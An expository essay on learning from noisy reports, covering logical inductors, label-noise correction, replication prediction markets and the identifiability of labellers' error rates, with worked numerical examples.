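The repair assumes that the report sentences are certain. Some probabilists argue that every reasoner has a boundary at which it must take its data as given. A camera may be unreliable, but the program that reads its output receives definite bits and can infer from them what light hit the lens. If the cable between the camera and the program is unreliable too, the given data are the bits that come out of the cable. Faults inside the program are the responsibility of its engineers, who can run each computation on separate hardware and compare the results.

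The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who called his view radical probabilism, denied that evidence has to begin with something certain. A person might glimpse a cloth in dim light and become 80% sure that it is red. On the orthodox view, they must have learned something with certainty that justifies the 80%, but it is hard to say what. They could be wrong that they saw a cloth at all. They know nothing about the individual cells in their retina, which sharpens contrast and colour before it sends a signal to the brain, and the optic nerve adds noise. Jeffrey therefore allowed experience to move a probability directly to 80%, without any certain observation.

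This is a reasonable description of people, since nobody can point to where, in a person, processing stops and observation begins. It is less convincing for a computer program, because its designers decide where input enters. Even a program that accepts uncertain evidence must at some point convert an incoming signal into that evidence. For a logical inductor, the boundary is the list of asserted sentences, and a machine that corrupts the list after receiving it is no longer running the algorithm. So the argument that a boundary exists succeeds for this kind of reasoner.

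However, the sentence settled at the boundary may be much less informative than a trial result. If a clerk can mistype the outcome, "the trial team reported success" might be false, and the safe sentence to settle is "the database contains an entry for success". Each such substitution adds a step between the settled sentence and the claim, and each step needs its own link. Suppose that, after the entry appears, "the instrument works" costs 90 cents and "the clerk copied the result correctly" costs 99. Coherence then guarantees only that c costs at least 89 cents, since the instrument and the clerk might never fail together.

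The second objection from Jeffrey's defenders is that a Bayesian who updates on the bits needs hypotheses about the whole channel between the world and the data, including the camera, the cable, the clerk and whatever decides which results get published. The usual proofs that Bayesian learning finds the truth assume realisability, meaning that the true hypothesis has a positive prior probability. An unreliable cable only adds one more step to a model that already covers an unreliable camera, but some channels contain people or programs as complex as the reasoner. Two perfect predictors can't play rock-paper-scissors against each other, because each would foresee the other's move and choose the one that beats it.

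A Bayesian may never settle on a hypothesis if the true one is not among those considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but a Bayesian considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 1/3 and that it is 2/3, and gives each a prior probability of 1/2. After any sequence of tosses, the odds in favour of 2/3 are 2^d to 1, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. Because the coin is fair, d almost surely reaches both +10 and −10 infinitely often. The Bayesian will therefore keep switching between being more than 99.9% sure of one false hypothesis and being equally sure of the other.

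Adding the fair coin to the list of hypotheses solves this case but not the general problem. Suppose the coin lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on, with each run five times as long as the last. The overall share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/6 and 5/6, so no fixed probability of heads fits for long. One can add a hypothesis for this pattern too, but other patterns will still be missing.

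*Justifying the Norms of Inductive Inference* points out that the hypotheses scientists consider are often all false. Scientists then want the best of the false ones, and the likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence, may be the wrong measure for that. If the best hypothesis is the one whose largest error on future data is expected to be smallest, it will generally differ from the one with the highest likelihood. In that case, even with a perfect record of the reports, scientists would still have to decide how to weigh them.

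A logical inductor avoids part of this problem. Its traders only have to find mistakes in the prices, and they profit from reports that do settle. None of them has to describe the channel or be right about the world, so predicting the reports doesn't require realisability. Predicting the claims still requires a similar condition, because if the claims never settle, nothing corrects a false assumption about how they are connected to the reports.

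The coin example shows the difference. Suppose the deductive process asserts the result of every toss and also, wrongly, that exactly one of the two hypotheses is true. The price of heads on the next toss approaches 50 cents, which is correct, though neither hypothesis predicts it. The price of each hypothesis converges, as the theory guarantees, but the two prices add up to a dollar even though both hypotheses are false.

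## Random errors at a known rate

A known error rate can link reports to claims. Suppose a labeller marks claims as true or false, and each mark has the same chance η of being wrong, whatever the claim is about and whether or not it is true. Traders who know this noise rate can convert the price of a report into a price for the claim behind it. A learner can then get almost as much from noisy verdicts as from perfect ones, but it needs more of them.

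### The price of a report and the price of a claim

Let p be the probability of a claim and q the probability that the labeller will mark it as true. The labeller can do so correctly, when the claim is true, or by mistake, when it is false. Adding the two cases gives

q = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

With a noise rate of 0.1 and a claim of probability 0.8, a correct "true" has probability 0.72 and a mistaken one 0.02, so the report should cost 74 cents. Someone who sees only the price of the report can solve the equation for p:

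p = (q − η)/(1 − 2η) = (0.74 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.8

Noise pushes report prices towards 50 cents. At η = 0.1, a report on a claim that is certainly true is worth only 90 cents, and a report on one that is certainly false is worth 10. If a report costs 95 cents, the formula gives its claim a probability of 106%, so anyone who knows the noise rate should sell. The conversion also magnifies pricing mistakes. A one-cent error in the report price becomes an error in the claim price of 1.25 cents at η = 0.1, 5 cents at η = 0.4 and 50 cents at η = 0.49.

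The verdict then changes the claim's probability without settling whether it is true. A verdict of "true" raises the probability from 80% to 0.72/0.74, or about 97%, and a verdict of "false" lowers it to 0.08/0.26, or about 31%.

A market can also build the correction into a contract. Suppose a trader buys 1.25 shares of the report and promises to pay 12.5 cents at settlement. The package is worth $1.125 if the labeller marks the claim as true and −$0.125 otherwise. Averaged over the labeller's errors, it is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, the same as a share of the claim itself. The package costs 1.25 × 74 − 12.5 = 80 cents, which matches the claim's probability. At η = 0.4 the corresponding package pays $3 or loses $2, and at η = 0.49 it pays $25.50 or loses $24.50. The average is still right, but a trader needs many such bets to get a result close to it.

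### Errors that no efficient trader can predict

These calculations assume that somebody already has p and η. A logical inductor can arrive at the right report price without them if the reports are pseudorandom. Garrabrant and colleagues make that idea exact with weightings. For an efficient sequence of decidable sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, let tᵢ be 1 if the theory proves φᵢ and 0 if it refutes it. A weighting assigns each sentence a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total, and so describes a way of choosing which sentences to bet on. An efficient program must produce the weights, and they may depend continuously on the market's prices. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency q if, for every such weighting,

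(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ) → q as n grows

By the theorem on pseudorandom frequencies, the price Pₙ(φₙ) then approaches q as well.

To see why, suppose the price fell below q − ε infinitely often and a trader bought each time. Unlike the trader behind provability induction, it would lose some of its bets. But in the long run a fraction q of its shares would pay out, so its average gain per share would be at least ε. Its running total could be negative only for a limited time, so its losses would be bounded while its gains grew without limit. Individual errors in the verdicts therefore don't prevent the market from learning, as long as their frequency is stable.

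Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute the digits in time. If no efficient method predicts these digits, the price of "the nth such digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The same digits can define a noisy labeller that gives the wrong verdict on claim n exactly when the nth digit is a 7. This labeller is deterministic, but for every efficient trader it has a noise rate of 10%. If all the claims are true, the price on day n of "the labeller will mark claim n as true" approaches 90 cents as n grows. Each price then goes to $1 or $0 when the verdict arrives.

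If only 80% of the claims are true and no efficient trader can predict which, the report price approaches 74 cents when the labeller mislabels 10% of true claims and 10% of false claims. An overall error rate of 10% does not by itself determine the price. If all the errors fell on true claims, the labeller would mark only 70% of claims as true, and if they all fell on false claims, it would mark 90% as true.

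A stronger version of the theorem allows the frequency to vary from one sentence to the next. If an efficient rule can calculate a probability pₙ for each claim, and the errors are unpredictable, the report prices approach η + (1 − 2η)pₙ. This version also covers errors that come in clusters. Suppose a laboratory tests samples in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each batch has a 10% chance of contamination that reverses all its results. The overall share of errors never settles, because each new batch is larger than all the earlier ones combined. For such sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues consider only patient weightings, which place a limited total weight on the sentences that appear while an earlier verdict is pending. If the frequencies are right for all patient weightings, the prices still approach them. No efficient trader could have done better than the market, though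 it may look badly calibrated for a long time after a large batch is contaminated.

The theorem also shows how provability induction fails if a deductive process asserts noisy verdicts as if they settled the claims. For an efficient sequence of true claims, the price on day n would approach 90 cents instead of $1. Later, the price of one claim in ten would fall to 0 and stay there. Convergence and limit coherence would still hold as long as the verdicts never contradicted one another.

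Truly random verdicts raise the same problem as the webcam feed, because a deductive process has to be computable. In a footnote, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine taking a series of sentences and tossing a weighted coin for each one to decide whether to add it or its negation as an axiom. The series would almost surely be pseudorandom with the coin's frequency, but some program must be able to list the axioms. Any given program has probability 0 of matching an endless series of independent tosses, and there are only countably many programs, so the probability that any of them matches is also 0. A deductive process can reproduce any finite stretch of random verdicts from a table, but the theorem is about infinite sequences. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers errors that some program generates and no efficient trader can foresee, like those of the π labeller.

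### How many more verdicts a learner needs

Like the inductor's other guarantees, this theorem gives no bound on the time it takes. Learning theory gives such bounds for a simpler task. In *Learning from Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1987) studied a learner that tries to identify the correct rule among N candidates, such as a rule for telling which samples contain a substance. The learner receives randomly drawn examples with labels. Each correct label is reversed with probability η, independently of the others, which is called random classification noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner should find a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new examples. This standard, introduced by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, is called probably approximately correct learning.

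Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees with a fraction η of them, since it conflicts only with the wrong ones. A rule that errs on a fraction ε of examples disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)ε. This is the report-price formula again, with ε in place of p. The gap between the two rules is (1 − 2η)ε, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse of its square. The learner succeeds if the number of examples m satisfies

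m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

Noise multiplies the bound for perfect labels by 1/(1 − 2η)². The table gives this factor and the resulting number of examples for 1,000 candidate rules, a permitted error of 10% and a 95% chance of success. The last column is about repeated verdicts on a single claim.

| Noise rate η | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Examples by the bound | Chance that the majority of five verdicts is wrong |
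|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,100 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3,300 | 0.9% |
| 0.4 | 25 | 53,000 | 31.7% |
| 0.49 | 2,500 | 5.3 million | 48.1% |

*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends the result from finite lists of rules to infinite classes, measuring their richness by the VC dimension d, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way. At a noise rate of 1/2 − Δ, about d/(εΔ²) examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. Since Δ is half of 1 − 2η, this number grows with noise in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², as it does for finite lists.

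Even with enough examples, a computer may not be able to find the best rule quickly. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is intractable in general, although they give an efficient algorithm for one important class of logical formulas. Michael Kearns later described a broad class of noise-tolerant methods called statistical query learning. A statistical query learner asks for averages instead of looking at individual examples. It might ask how often the label is "true" among examples whose third bit is 1, and it receives an answer accurate to within a chosen tolerance. If the true figure is 70% and the noise rate is 0.1, the noisy data will show about 66%, and the inverted formula recovers the 70%. Kearns proved that any class of rules efficiently learnable from such queries is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise.

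Parity rules are a notable example of rules that are easy to learn from perfect labels but seem hard to learn from noisy ones. A parity rule labels a string of bits "true" if the number of 1s in some hidden selection of positions is odd. Each perfectly labeled example gives one linear equation about the hidden selection, and a computer can solve these equations quickly. With 100 positions it needs at least 100 equations, and at a noise rate of 0.1 the chance that 100 labels are all correct is about 1 in 38,000. Averages don't help, because any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings. Kearns proved that statistical queries can't identify parity rules efficiently, and he knew of no other efficient method that tolerates noise.

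A logical inductor eventually learns any fixed parity rule from noisy verdicts, because one of its traders has that rule written into its program. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ parity rules on 100 positions, and the algorithm starts almost all of the corresponding traders with tiny weights. With perfect verdicts, a single trader could solve the equations and soon begin to profit. With noisy verdicts, the market may not learn the rule until the trader with the right rule has accumulated enough money to move the price. The same guarantee about the limit holds in both cases, despite the very large difference in speed.

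### Correcting the loss

Machine-learning systems usually learn by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far a prediction is from the label. If some labels are wrong, the system minimises the wrong quantity. Natarajan and colleagues showed in 2013 how to correct for this, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) restates their formula. It allows class-conditional noise, in which the labeller marks a true claim as false with probability a and a false claim as true with probability b. Let L₁ be the loss a prediction would incur if the claim were true and L₀ the loss if it were false. The learner then counts

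- [(1 − b)L₁ − aL₀]/(1 − a − b) when the label is "true"
- [(1 − a)L₀ − bL₁]/(1 − a − b) when the label is "false"

Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 80%, and the loss is the squared distance from the truth, so L₁ = 0.04 and L₀ = 0.64. With a = b = 0.1, the corrected loss is −0.035 for a "true" label and 0.715 for a "false" one. If the claim is true, 90% of labels will be "true", and the average corrected loss is 0.9 × (−0.035) + 0.1 × 0.715 = 0.04. If the claim is false, the same calculation gives 0.64. The average corrected loss therefore equals the true loss, although the corrected loss for any one label does not, as with the package of 1.25 report shares.

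*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that a corrected loss can be negative even when the original never is. It also considers a learner that counts mistakes when the noise rate is the same for both classes. The correction then only rescales and shifts the count, so it doesn't change which rule is best. This is why Angluin and Laird's learner can pick the rule with the fewest disagreements without any correction.

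With more than two possible labels, a noise matrix T lists the probability that each true label turns into each observed one. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of T, so that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss under the true label. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) describes training the network on the noisy labels and then correcting the probabilities it produces. For two classes, this amounts to letting the market price the reported outcome and then converting that price into a probability of the true outcome.

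All these methods fail at η = 1/2. A labeller with that noise rate is equally likely to mark true and false claims as true, so its verdicts carry no information about the claim. Every report costs 50 cents regardless of the claim, and every rule, including the correct one, disagrees with half the labels. The noise matrix has no inverse, and the formulas for the price, the loss and the number of examples all divide by zero. Above 1/2 the verdicts become useful again to anyone who knows the rate and reverses each mark, because a labeller that is wrong 90% of the time is then as informative as one that is right 90% of the time. With class-conditional noise, the methods fail when a + b = 1, for example when a test comes out positive for 30% of true claims and 30% of false ones.

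### What repetition buys

A learner that wants a general rule can average over many claims, but someone who wants to know about one claim needs several verdicts on it. Suppose five labellers judge the claim independently, each with a noise rate of 0.1, and the majority decides. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them err, which has probability

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

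or about 0.9%. If the majority settles the bet, the report on a claim of probability 0.8 is worth 79.5 cents instead of 74, so the report price is nearly the claim's own probability.

Repeating a verdict and taking the majority is much less effective when the noise rate is near 0.5. At a noise rate of 0.4, it takes about 130 verdicts to bring the majority's error rate down to 1%, and at 0.49 it takes about 13,500. All these figures hold only if the errors are independent.

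A learner trying to find a general rule usually needs fewer labels if it labels new examples instead of relabeling old ones. With 1,000 candidate rules and η = 0.1, labeling each example five times would reduce the bound from 3,300 examples to about 2,200, but would require 11,000 labels. Repeated labeling makes sense here only if the examples themselves are scarce or expensive.

### Replication markets

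Social scientists have run markets that settle on the result of a replication, which repeats a published study with new data. A share pays out if the replication succeeds, which usually means it finds a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. The replication's design determines the two error rates. Power is the probability that the replication succeeds if the effect is real. If the effect isn't real, the usual test at the 5% level still succeeds 2.5% of the time, because half of the significant results will be in the original direction.

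Suppose there is a 60% chance that an effect is real, and the replication has a power of 0.9 and a 0.025 chance of succeeding if the effect is not real. The share should trade at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.55. A trader who reads 55 cents as the probability that the effect is real would underestimate it by five points. After a successful replication, that probability rises to 0.54/0.55, or 98%. After a failure, it falls to 0.06/0.45, or 13%.

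In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) applied the same reasoning to 44 studies from leading psychology journals. Just under 50 researchers took part in each of two rounds, with $100 each to trade over two weeks. They could not bet on their own replications. An automated market maker quoted a price for every study at all times. Of the 41 replications finished in time, 16 succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets correctly predicted 29 of the 41 results, or 71%. A survey of the same traders beforehand was right 58% of the time.

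Dreber and colleagues then converted the prices into probabilities that the effects were real. The median was 56% after the original study. They estimated a median of only 9% before that study, which suggests that the journals favoured surprising hypotheses. A successful replication raised the median to 98%, and a failed one left it at 6%. No later event settles these converted figures, so their accuracy depends on the prices and error rates used to calculate them.

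Replication Index's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) objects that the markets' record was not significantly better than always betting on failure, which would have been right for 25 of the 41 studies (61%). This is a fair criticism of the hit rate, although nobody knew beforehand that most of the replications would fail. But it ignores the order of the prices, which helped predict which studies would succeed.

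Larger samples confirm that the prices are informative. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled 103 findings from four projects, including 40 of the studies from Dreber and colleagues. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, and the correlation between price and outcome was 0.58. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) added classic findings in social psychology and decision making. The correlation there was weaker, at 0.43, and the markets and survey had the same hit rate.

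| Project | Findings | Average price | Replicated | Markets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 56% | 38% | 70% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 63% | 62% | 86% |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues | 28 | 70% | 57% | 64% |

In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used market prices to choose which experiments to replicate. First, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The researchers then tried to replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 chosen at random from the rest. Of the top 12, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom 12. This is good evidence that traders can tell strong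 findings from weak ones, even if they misjudge the overall rate of success.

The largest forecasting effort is part of SCORE, a programme of 865 researchers described in the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Two teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers, one with surveys and markets and the other with structured group discussion. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checks both sets of forecasts against 37 high-powered replications. The markets team was right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, each method ranked the one that replicated higher about 76% of the time.

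Automated forecasts of replicability have had mixed results. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that three AI systems built for SCORE could not tell replicable claims from the others. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, none of the 10 teams in the first round of a later public competition did better than giving every claim a 50% probability. In the second round, the best model from each of the 15 teams did.

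Noise in the replications accounts for only a small part of the human forecasters' errors. If 60% of the effects were real and the replications had the error rates assumed above, a trader who knew which effects were real would correctly predict 90% of the outcomes for real effects and 97.5% for the others, or 93% overall. The markets got 73% right. If the replications really do have a power of 0.9, most of the markets' mistakes must come from traders not knowing which effects are real.

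That condition may not hold, because planners often calculate power from the original effect size, which tends to be too large. A replication with 90% power to detect the original effect has only about 37% power if the true effect is half that size. The share in the example would then be worth 23 cents instead of 55. Traders who took the planned power at face value would therefore price shares too high, which fits the pooled data, where the average price was 63 cents but only 49% of findings replicated. Traders may also have believed too many of the original findings, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from prices alone. The Social Science Replication Project used larger samples, which gave its final stage 90% power to detect an effect half the original size. Its average price was close to its replication rate, and its markets had the best hit rate, but with 21 findings this may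 be luck.

The error rates also depend on what counts as a success. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. 49% of the papers replicated by the usual criterion of a significant result in the original direction, but the figure ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria. A contract must therefore name its criterion before trading starts, and anyone who converts the price into a probability that the claim is true needs the error rates for that criterion.

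## Systematic errors and what reports alone cannot reveal

Random errors limit how sure a market can become, because some verdicts go against even the best-informed trader. Systematic errors don't, because they depend on what a claim is about and traders can learn to predict them. The market can therefore become as sure of the wrong verdicts as of the right ones.

### Convergence to the source's answers

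Suppose a laboratory tests athletes' samples for a banned drug, and the test also reacts to a common cough medicine. Every sample from an athlete who takes the medicine tests positive, although none of these athletes takes the drug. Suppose the deductive process asserts each result as a fact, such as "sample 12 contains the drug". For the market, these false sentences are theorems. If a program can efficiently list them, provability induction applies, and the price of the nth one on day n approaches $1.

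A trader that bets on the truth sells these shares. For each share it sells at 80 cents, it later owes a dollar, so it loses 20 cents. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, the Budgeter cuts this trader's orders to zero once its budget is gone. The traders who buy at 80 cents gain what the seller loses, and their purchases push the price up. They need to know only that the laboratory reports this kind of sample as positive, and nothing about the drug itself.

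Prices converge in the same way to the answers of any source that doesn't contradict itself. The market's record would even look excellent, since almost every share it priced near $1 would pay out.

Settling bets on the reports keeps the false sentences out of the deductive process, but it doesn't help anyone learn whether the samples contain the drug. The price of "the laboratory will report sample n as positive" still approaches $1. Someone who assumes random errors at a rate of 10% would convert that price into a probability of (1 − 0.1)/0.8 = 112.5% that the sample contains the drug. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the assumption must be wrong for these samples. But the laboratory could be always right or always wrong about them, since both can produce the same reports.

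### What more data cannot decide

To convert reports into claims, or to correct a loss, a learner needs the error rates. It would be convenient to estimate them from the reports themselves. Let a and b again be the rates at which the source mislabels true and false claims respectively, and let p be the share of claims that are true. The share marked as true is then

q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

Suppose that q is 55%. Many combinations of p, a and b fit.

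| Claims that are true | True claims marked false | False claims marked true | Claims marked true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| 70% | 21% | 0% | 55% |
| 50% | 0% | 10% | 55% |

Every value of p from 0 to 100% fits for some choice of a and b. With a million verdicts, we could estimate the 55% to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but all three rows would fit as well as before. A Bayesian who starts with a probability of one third for each row will still have those probabilities after a million verdicts, because any given sequence of verdicts is equally likely under all three rows.

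A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, ask whether someone who knew the exact distribution of everything observable could in principle recover the quantity. If not, no statistical method can estimate it reliably, however large the sample.

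Along with the verdict on each claim, a learner may see features such as an athlete's age and sport. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out that these features don't make the error rates identifiable without further assumptions, even if errors depend only on whether the claim is true.

### Claims whose truth is certain

One such assumption is that the truth is certain for some kinds of claim. Let p(x) be the share of true claims among those with features x, and suppose for now that a and b are the same for all of them. The share marked as true is then

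q(x) = b + (1 − a − b)p(x)

The source marks a share 1 − a of claims as true if they belong to a kind that is always true, and a share b if they belong to a kind that is always false. If a + b is less than 1, these are the highest and lowest values q(x) can take, so the learner doesn't need to know beforehand which claims are certain. Researchers call these certain claims anchor points. Suppose both kinds exist, and the highest rate of "true" verdicts for any kind of claim is 85% and the lowest is 5%. Then a is 15%, b is 5%, and an overall rate of 55% means that (0.55 − 0.05)/0.8 = 62.5% of claims are true.

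*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) states a more general condition. The researchers were working on detectors for neutrons from nuclear material, which also respond to gamma rays. Physicists would like to train a classifier on pulses from known sources, but fission produces both neutrons and gamma rays, so around half of the pulses from a "neutron" source may come from gamma rays.

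One could measure this contamination with the help of a pure gamma source. Suppose 80% of gamma pulses are short and 20% are medium, while half of neutron pulses are medium and half are long. A source that emits equal numbers of both then gives 40% short, 35% medium and 25% long pulses. Subtracting a gamma share of 50% removes all the short pulses, and a larger share would leave a negative number of them. Since neutrons produce no short pulses, the largest share that one can subtract is the true contamination.

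This works because the neutron pattern contains no share of the gamma pattern. Blanchard and colleagues call two populations mutually irreducible if neither is a mixture containing the other. This condition and a total noise level below 1 together make the error rates identifiable, even if no pulse can be classified with certainty. Two bell curves of equal width satisfy the condition however much they overlap, because almost everything far out in each tail belongs to one class. If one curve is wider, it contains a share of the narrower one, and the condition fails.

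When the condition fails, the method overestimates the noise. If 10% of neutron pulses were short and 40% medium, the mixed source would give 45% short pulses, and one could subtract a gamma share of 56% instead of the correct 50%. Blanchard and colleagues prove that their solution corresponds to the largest amount of label noise compatible with the data. They also prove that any method must return this solution if it works for all pairs of distinct populations, treats the two classes alike, and is continuous and stable under small amounts of contamination. These results are a good reason to use the solution as a default, but one can't confirm from the data that the two populations are mutually irreducible.

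### Errors that vary from claim to claim

Anchor points give the error rates only for claims like the anchors. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a radiologist who may be almost perfect on clear X-rays and much worse on blurry ones. This is instance-dependent noise, where the error rates a(x) and b(x) vary with the item. The ambiguity in the table above then applies separately to each kind of claim. If 55% of blurry X-rays are read as positive, the share of these patients who are ill could be 55% or 70%, whatever the clear X-rays show.

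The paper's method requires a(x) + b(x) to be less than 1 for every item, so that a verdict of "true" always counts in favour of the claim. The drug test violates this condition for athletes on the cough medicine. They test positive whether or not they took the drug, so a(x) is 0 and b(x) is 1.

Repeating the verdicts doesn't help much against such errors. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared two kinds of artificial noise by corrupting the same dataset ten times with each. Noise that depended only on an item's class spread errors evenly over the class, while a language model that assigned the labels repeatedly got the same items wrong. Classifiers tended to be unsure about these items, which suggests where to look for mistakes. But uncertainty wouldn't reveal a mistake that a classifier had learned with confidence.

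Recent methods make the problem solvable by restricting how the error rates can vary. *MIND* (2026) assumes that an item's features determine a blend of a few error modes, each with its own table of error rates. It also assumes that a counterpart of anchor points exists in the feature space its neural network learns. The error rates are identifiable under these assumptions, but we can't check the assumptions from the noisy labels alone.

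A trusted audit avoids such assumptions by checking some of the claims directly. Suppose an audit shows that the source correctly marks at least 90% of true claims and at least 90% of false ones. If the source marks 55% of all claims true, at most 0.55/0.9 ≈ 61% can be true, because a larger share would produce more than 55% "true" verdicts. At least 50% must be true, because a smaller share would produce fewer than 55% "true" verdicts even if the source marked every true claim and a tenth of the false ones as true. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) derives such bounds and proves that no tighter ones follow from the same information.

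A logical inductor could use an audit directly. Suppose a trusted auditor settles one claim in ten, and no efficient trader can predict which. The sentence "claim n is true and the auditor selects it" always settles, because it is false if the auditor skips the claim. If 60% of the claims are true and traders can't predict which, the price of this sentence approaches 6 cents, and the price of "the auditor selects claim n" approaches 10 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives 60%, the share of claims that are true.

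Auditors have to select claims at random. If they prefer easy claims, the error rates they find won't apply to the rest. Even a random audit can miss an error confined to a rare kind of claim. If that kind makes up 1% of all claims, auditors have to check about 300 claims for a 95% chance of including at least one.

### Three independent reporters

Error rates can be identifiable even if nobody learns the truth about any claim. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records without knowing the patients' true responses. Their model assumes that observers' errors are independent given the truth, so all agreement beyond chance comes from the truth.

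Suppose Ada, Ben and Carl label the same claims, and each errs equally often on true and false ones. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their noise rates are η and η′, their rate of agreement A satisfies

2A − 1 = (1 − 2η)(1 − 2η′)

Suppose Ada and Ben agree on 74% of claims, Ada and Carl on 66%, and Ben and Carl on 62%. Each person's factor is 1 minus twice their noise rate. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of that pair's factors, so the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve Ada and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, the square of Ada's factor. Her factor is 0.8, so her noise rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for Ben and 30% for Carl. If Ada marks 58% of claims as true, the share of claims that are actually true is (0.58 − 0.1)/0.8 = 60%.

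The square root could also be −0.8. In that case all three labellers are wrong more often than right, with noise rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, and 40% of claims are true. The labels fit both solutions equally well, so one has to assume that the labellers do better than chance to choose between them.

In the general model, each labeller has separate error rates for true and false claims. With three labellers, these rates and the share of true claims make seven unknowns. There are eight possible patterns of labels, and their frequencies add up to 1, so seven of the frequencies are independent. With two labellers, there are five unknowns but only three independent frequencies. Allman and colleagues use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to prove that three labellers are enough to determine almost all values of the unknowns, except that true and false can be swapped. Having as many independent frequencies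 as unknowns would not guarantee this by itself. One exception is when a labeller's verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the algorithm for language models used as labellers. The algorithm uses provisional error rates to compute the probability that each claim is true, then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise. If Ada marks a claim as true and the other two mark it as false, the weights are 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0324 for true and 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.0224 for false. The claim therefore has a 59% probability of being true, although the majority marked it as false.

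The extra reporters can even be labels on different questions. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) considers pictures with several labels each. If the labels "fish" and "boat" are independent given whether a picture really shows water, they can serve as the second and third reporters on the claim that it shows water.

*InstanT* (2023) shows that three independent labels, but not two, can also identify error rates that vary from item to item. However, Kruskal's theorem applies only if the claims that share the same error rates include both true and false ones. If every athlete on the cough medicine is free of the drug, no number of reports on that group will reveal its error rates.

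Independence is a strong assumption, and the calculation can give wrong answers when it fails, as the drug test shows. Suppose 40% of samples contain the drug, 20% contain only the cough medicine, and 40% contain neither. Three laboratories use tests that react to both substances and otherwise err independently at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Their reports then have the same frequencies as the labels from Ada, Ben and Carl, so the calculation again gives 60% as the share of samples containing the drug and 10% as the first laboratory's false positive rate. The correct figures are 40% and 37%.

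The calculation identifies whatever property, once known, makes the laboratories' reports independent of one another. Here that property is "contains the drug or the medicine". Reports from a hundred laboratories with the same flaw would fit the model just as well, and they would make the estimate look more secure without correcting the error.

Chen and colleagues consider independence implausible for language models, which share training data, benchmarks and alignment procedures. They prove that if errors can depend on each other in any way, the reports are compatible with any share of true claims from 0 to 100%. Their one-line proof is that the reports could have the same distribution for true claims as for false ones, in which case every share would produce the same data. Assuming that true claims get at least as many positive reports as false ones doesn't help, because the two could still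 be equal. A method that always gives an interval, and whose interval contains the correct share 95% of the time in all such cases, must answer "between 0 and 100%" at least 90% of the time.

The reports become useful again when an external audit supplies error rates. Chen and colleagues used three language models to label toxic comments, and roughly halved the range of possible values for the share of comments that were toxic by recording which model gave which label instead of counting votes.

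### Two readers of the same evidence

If the reports don't settle a question, each person's prior opinion still matters. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, prove that the effect can be large even when people are almost sure how to read the reports.

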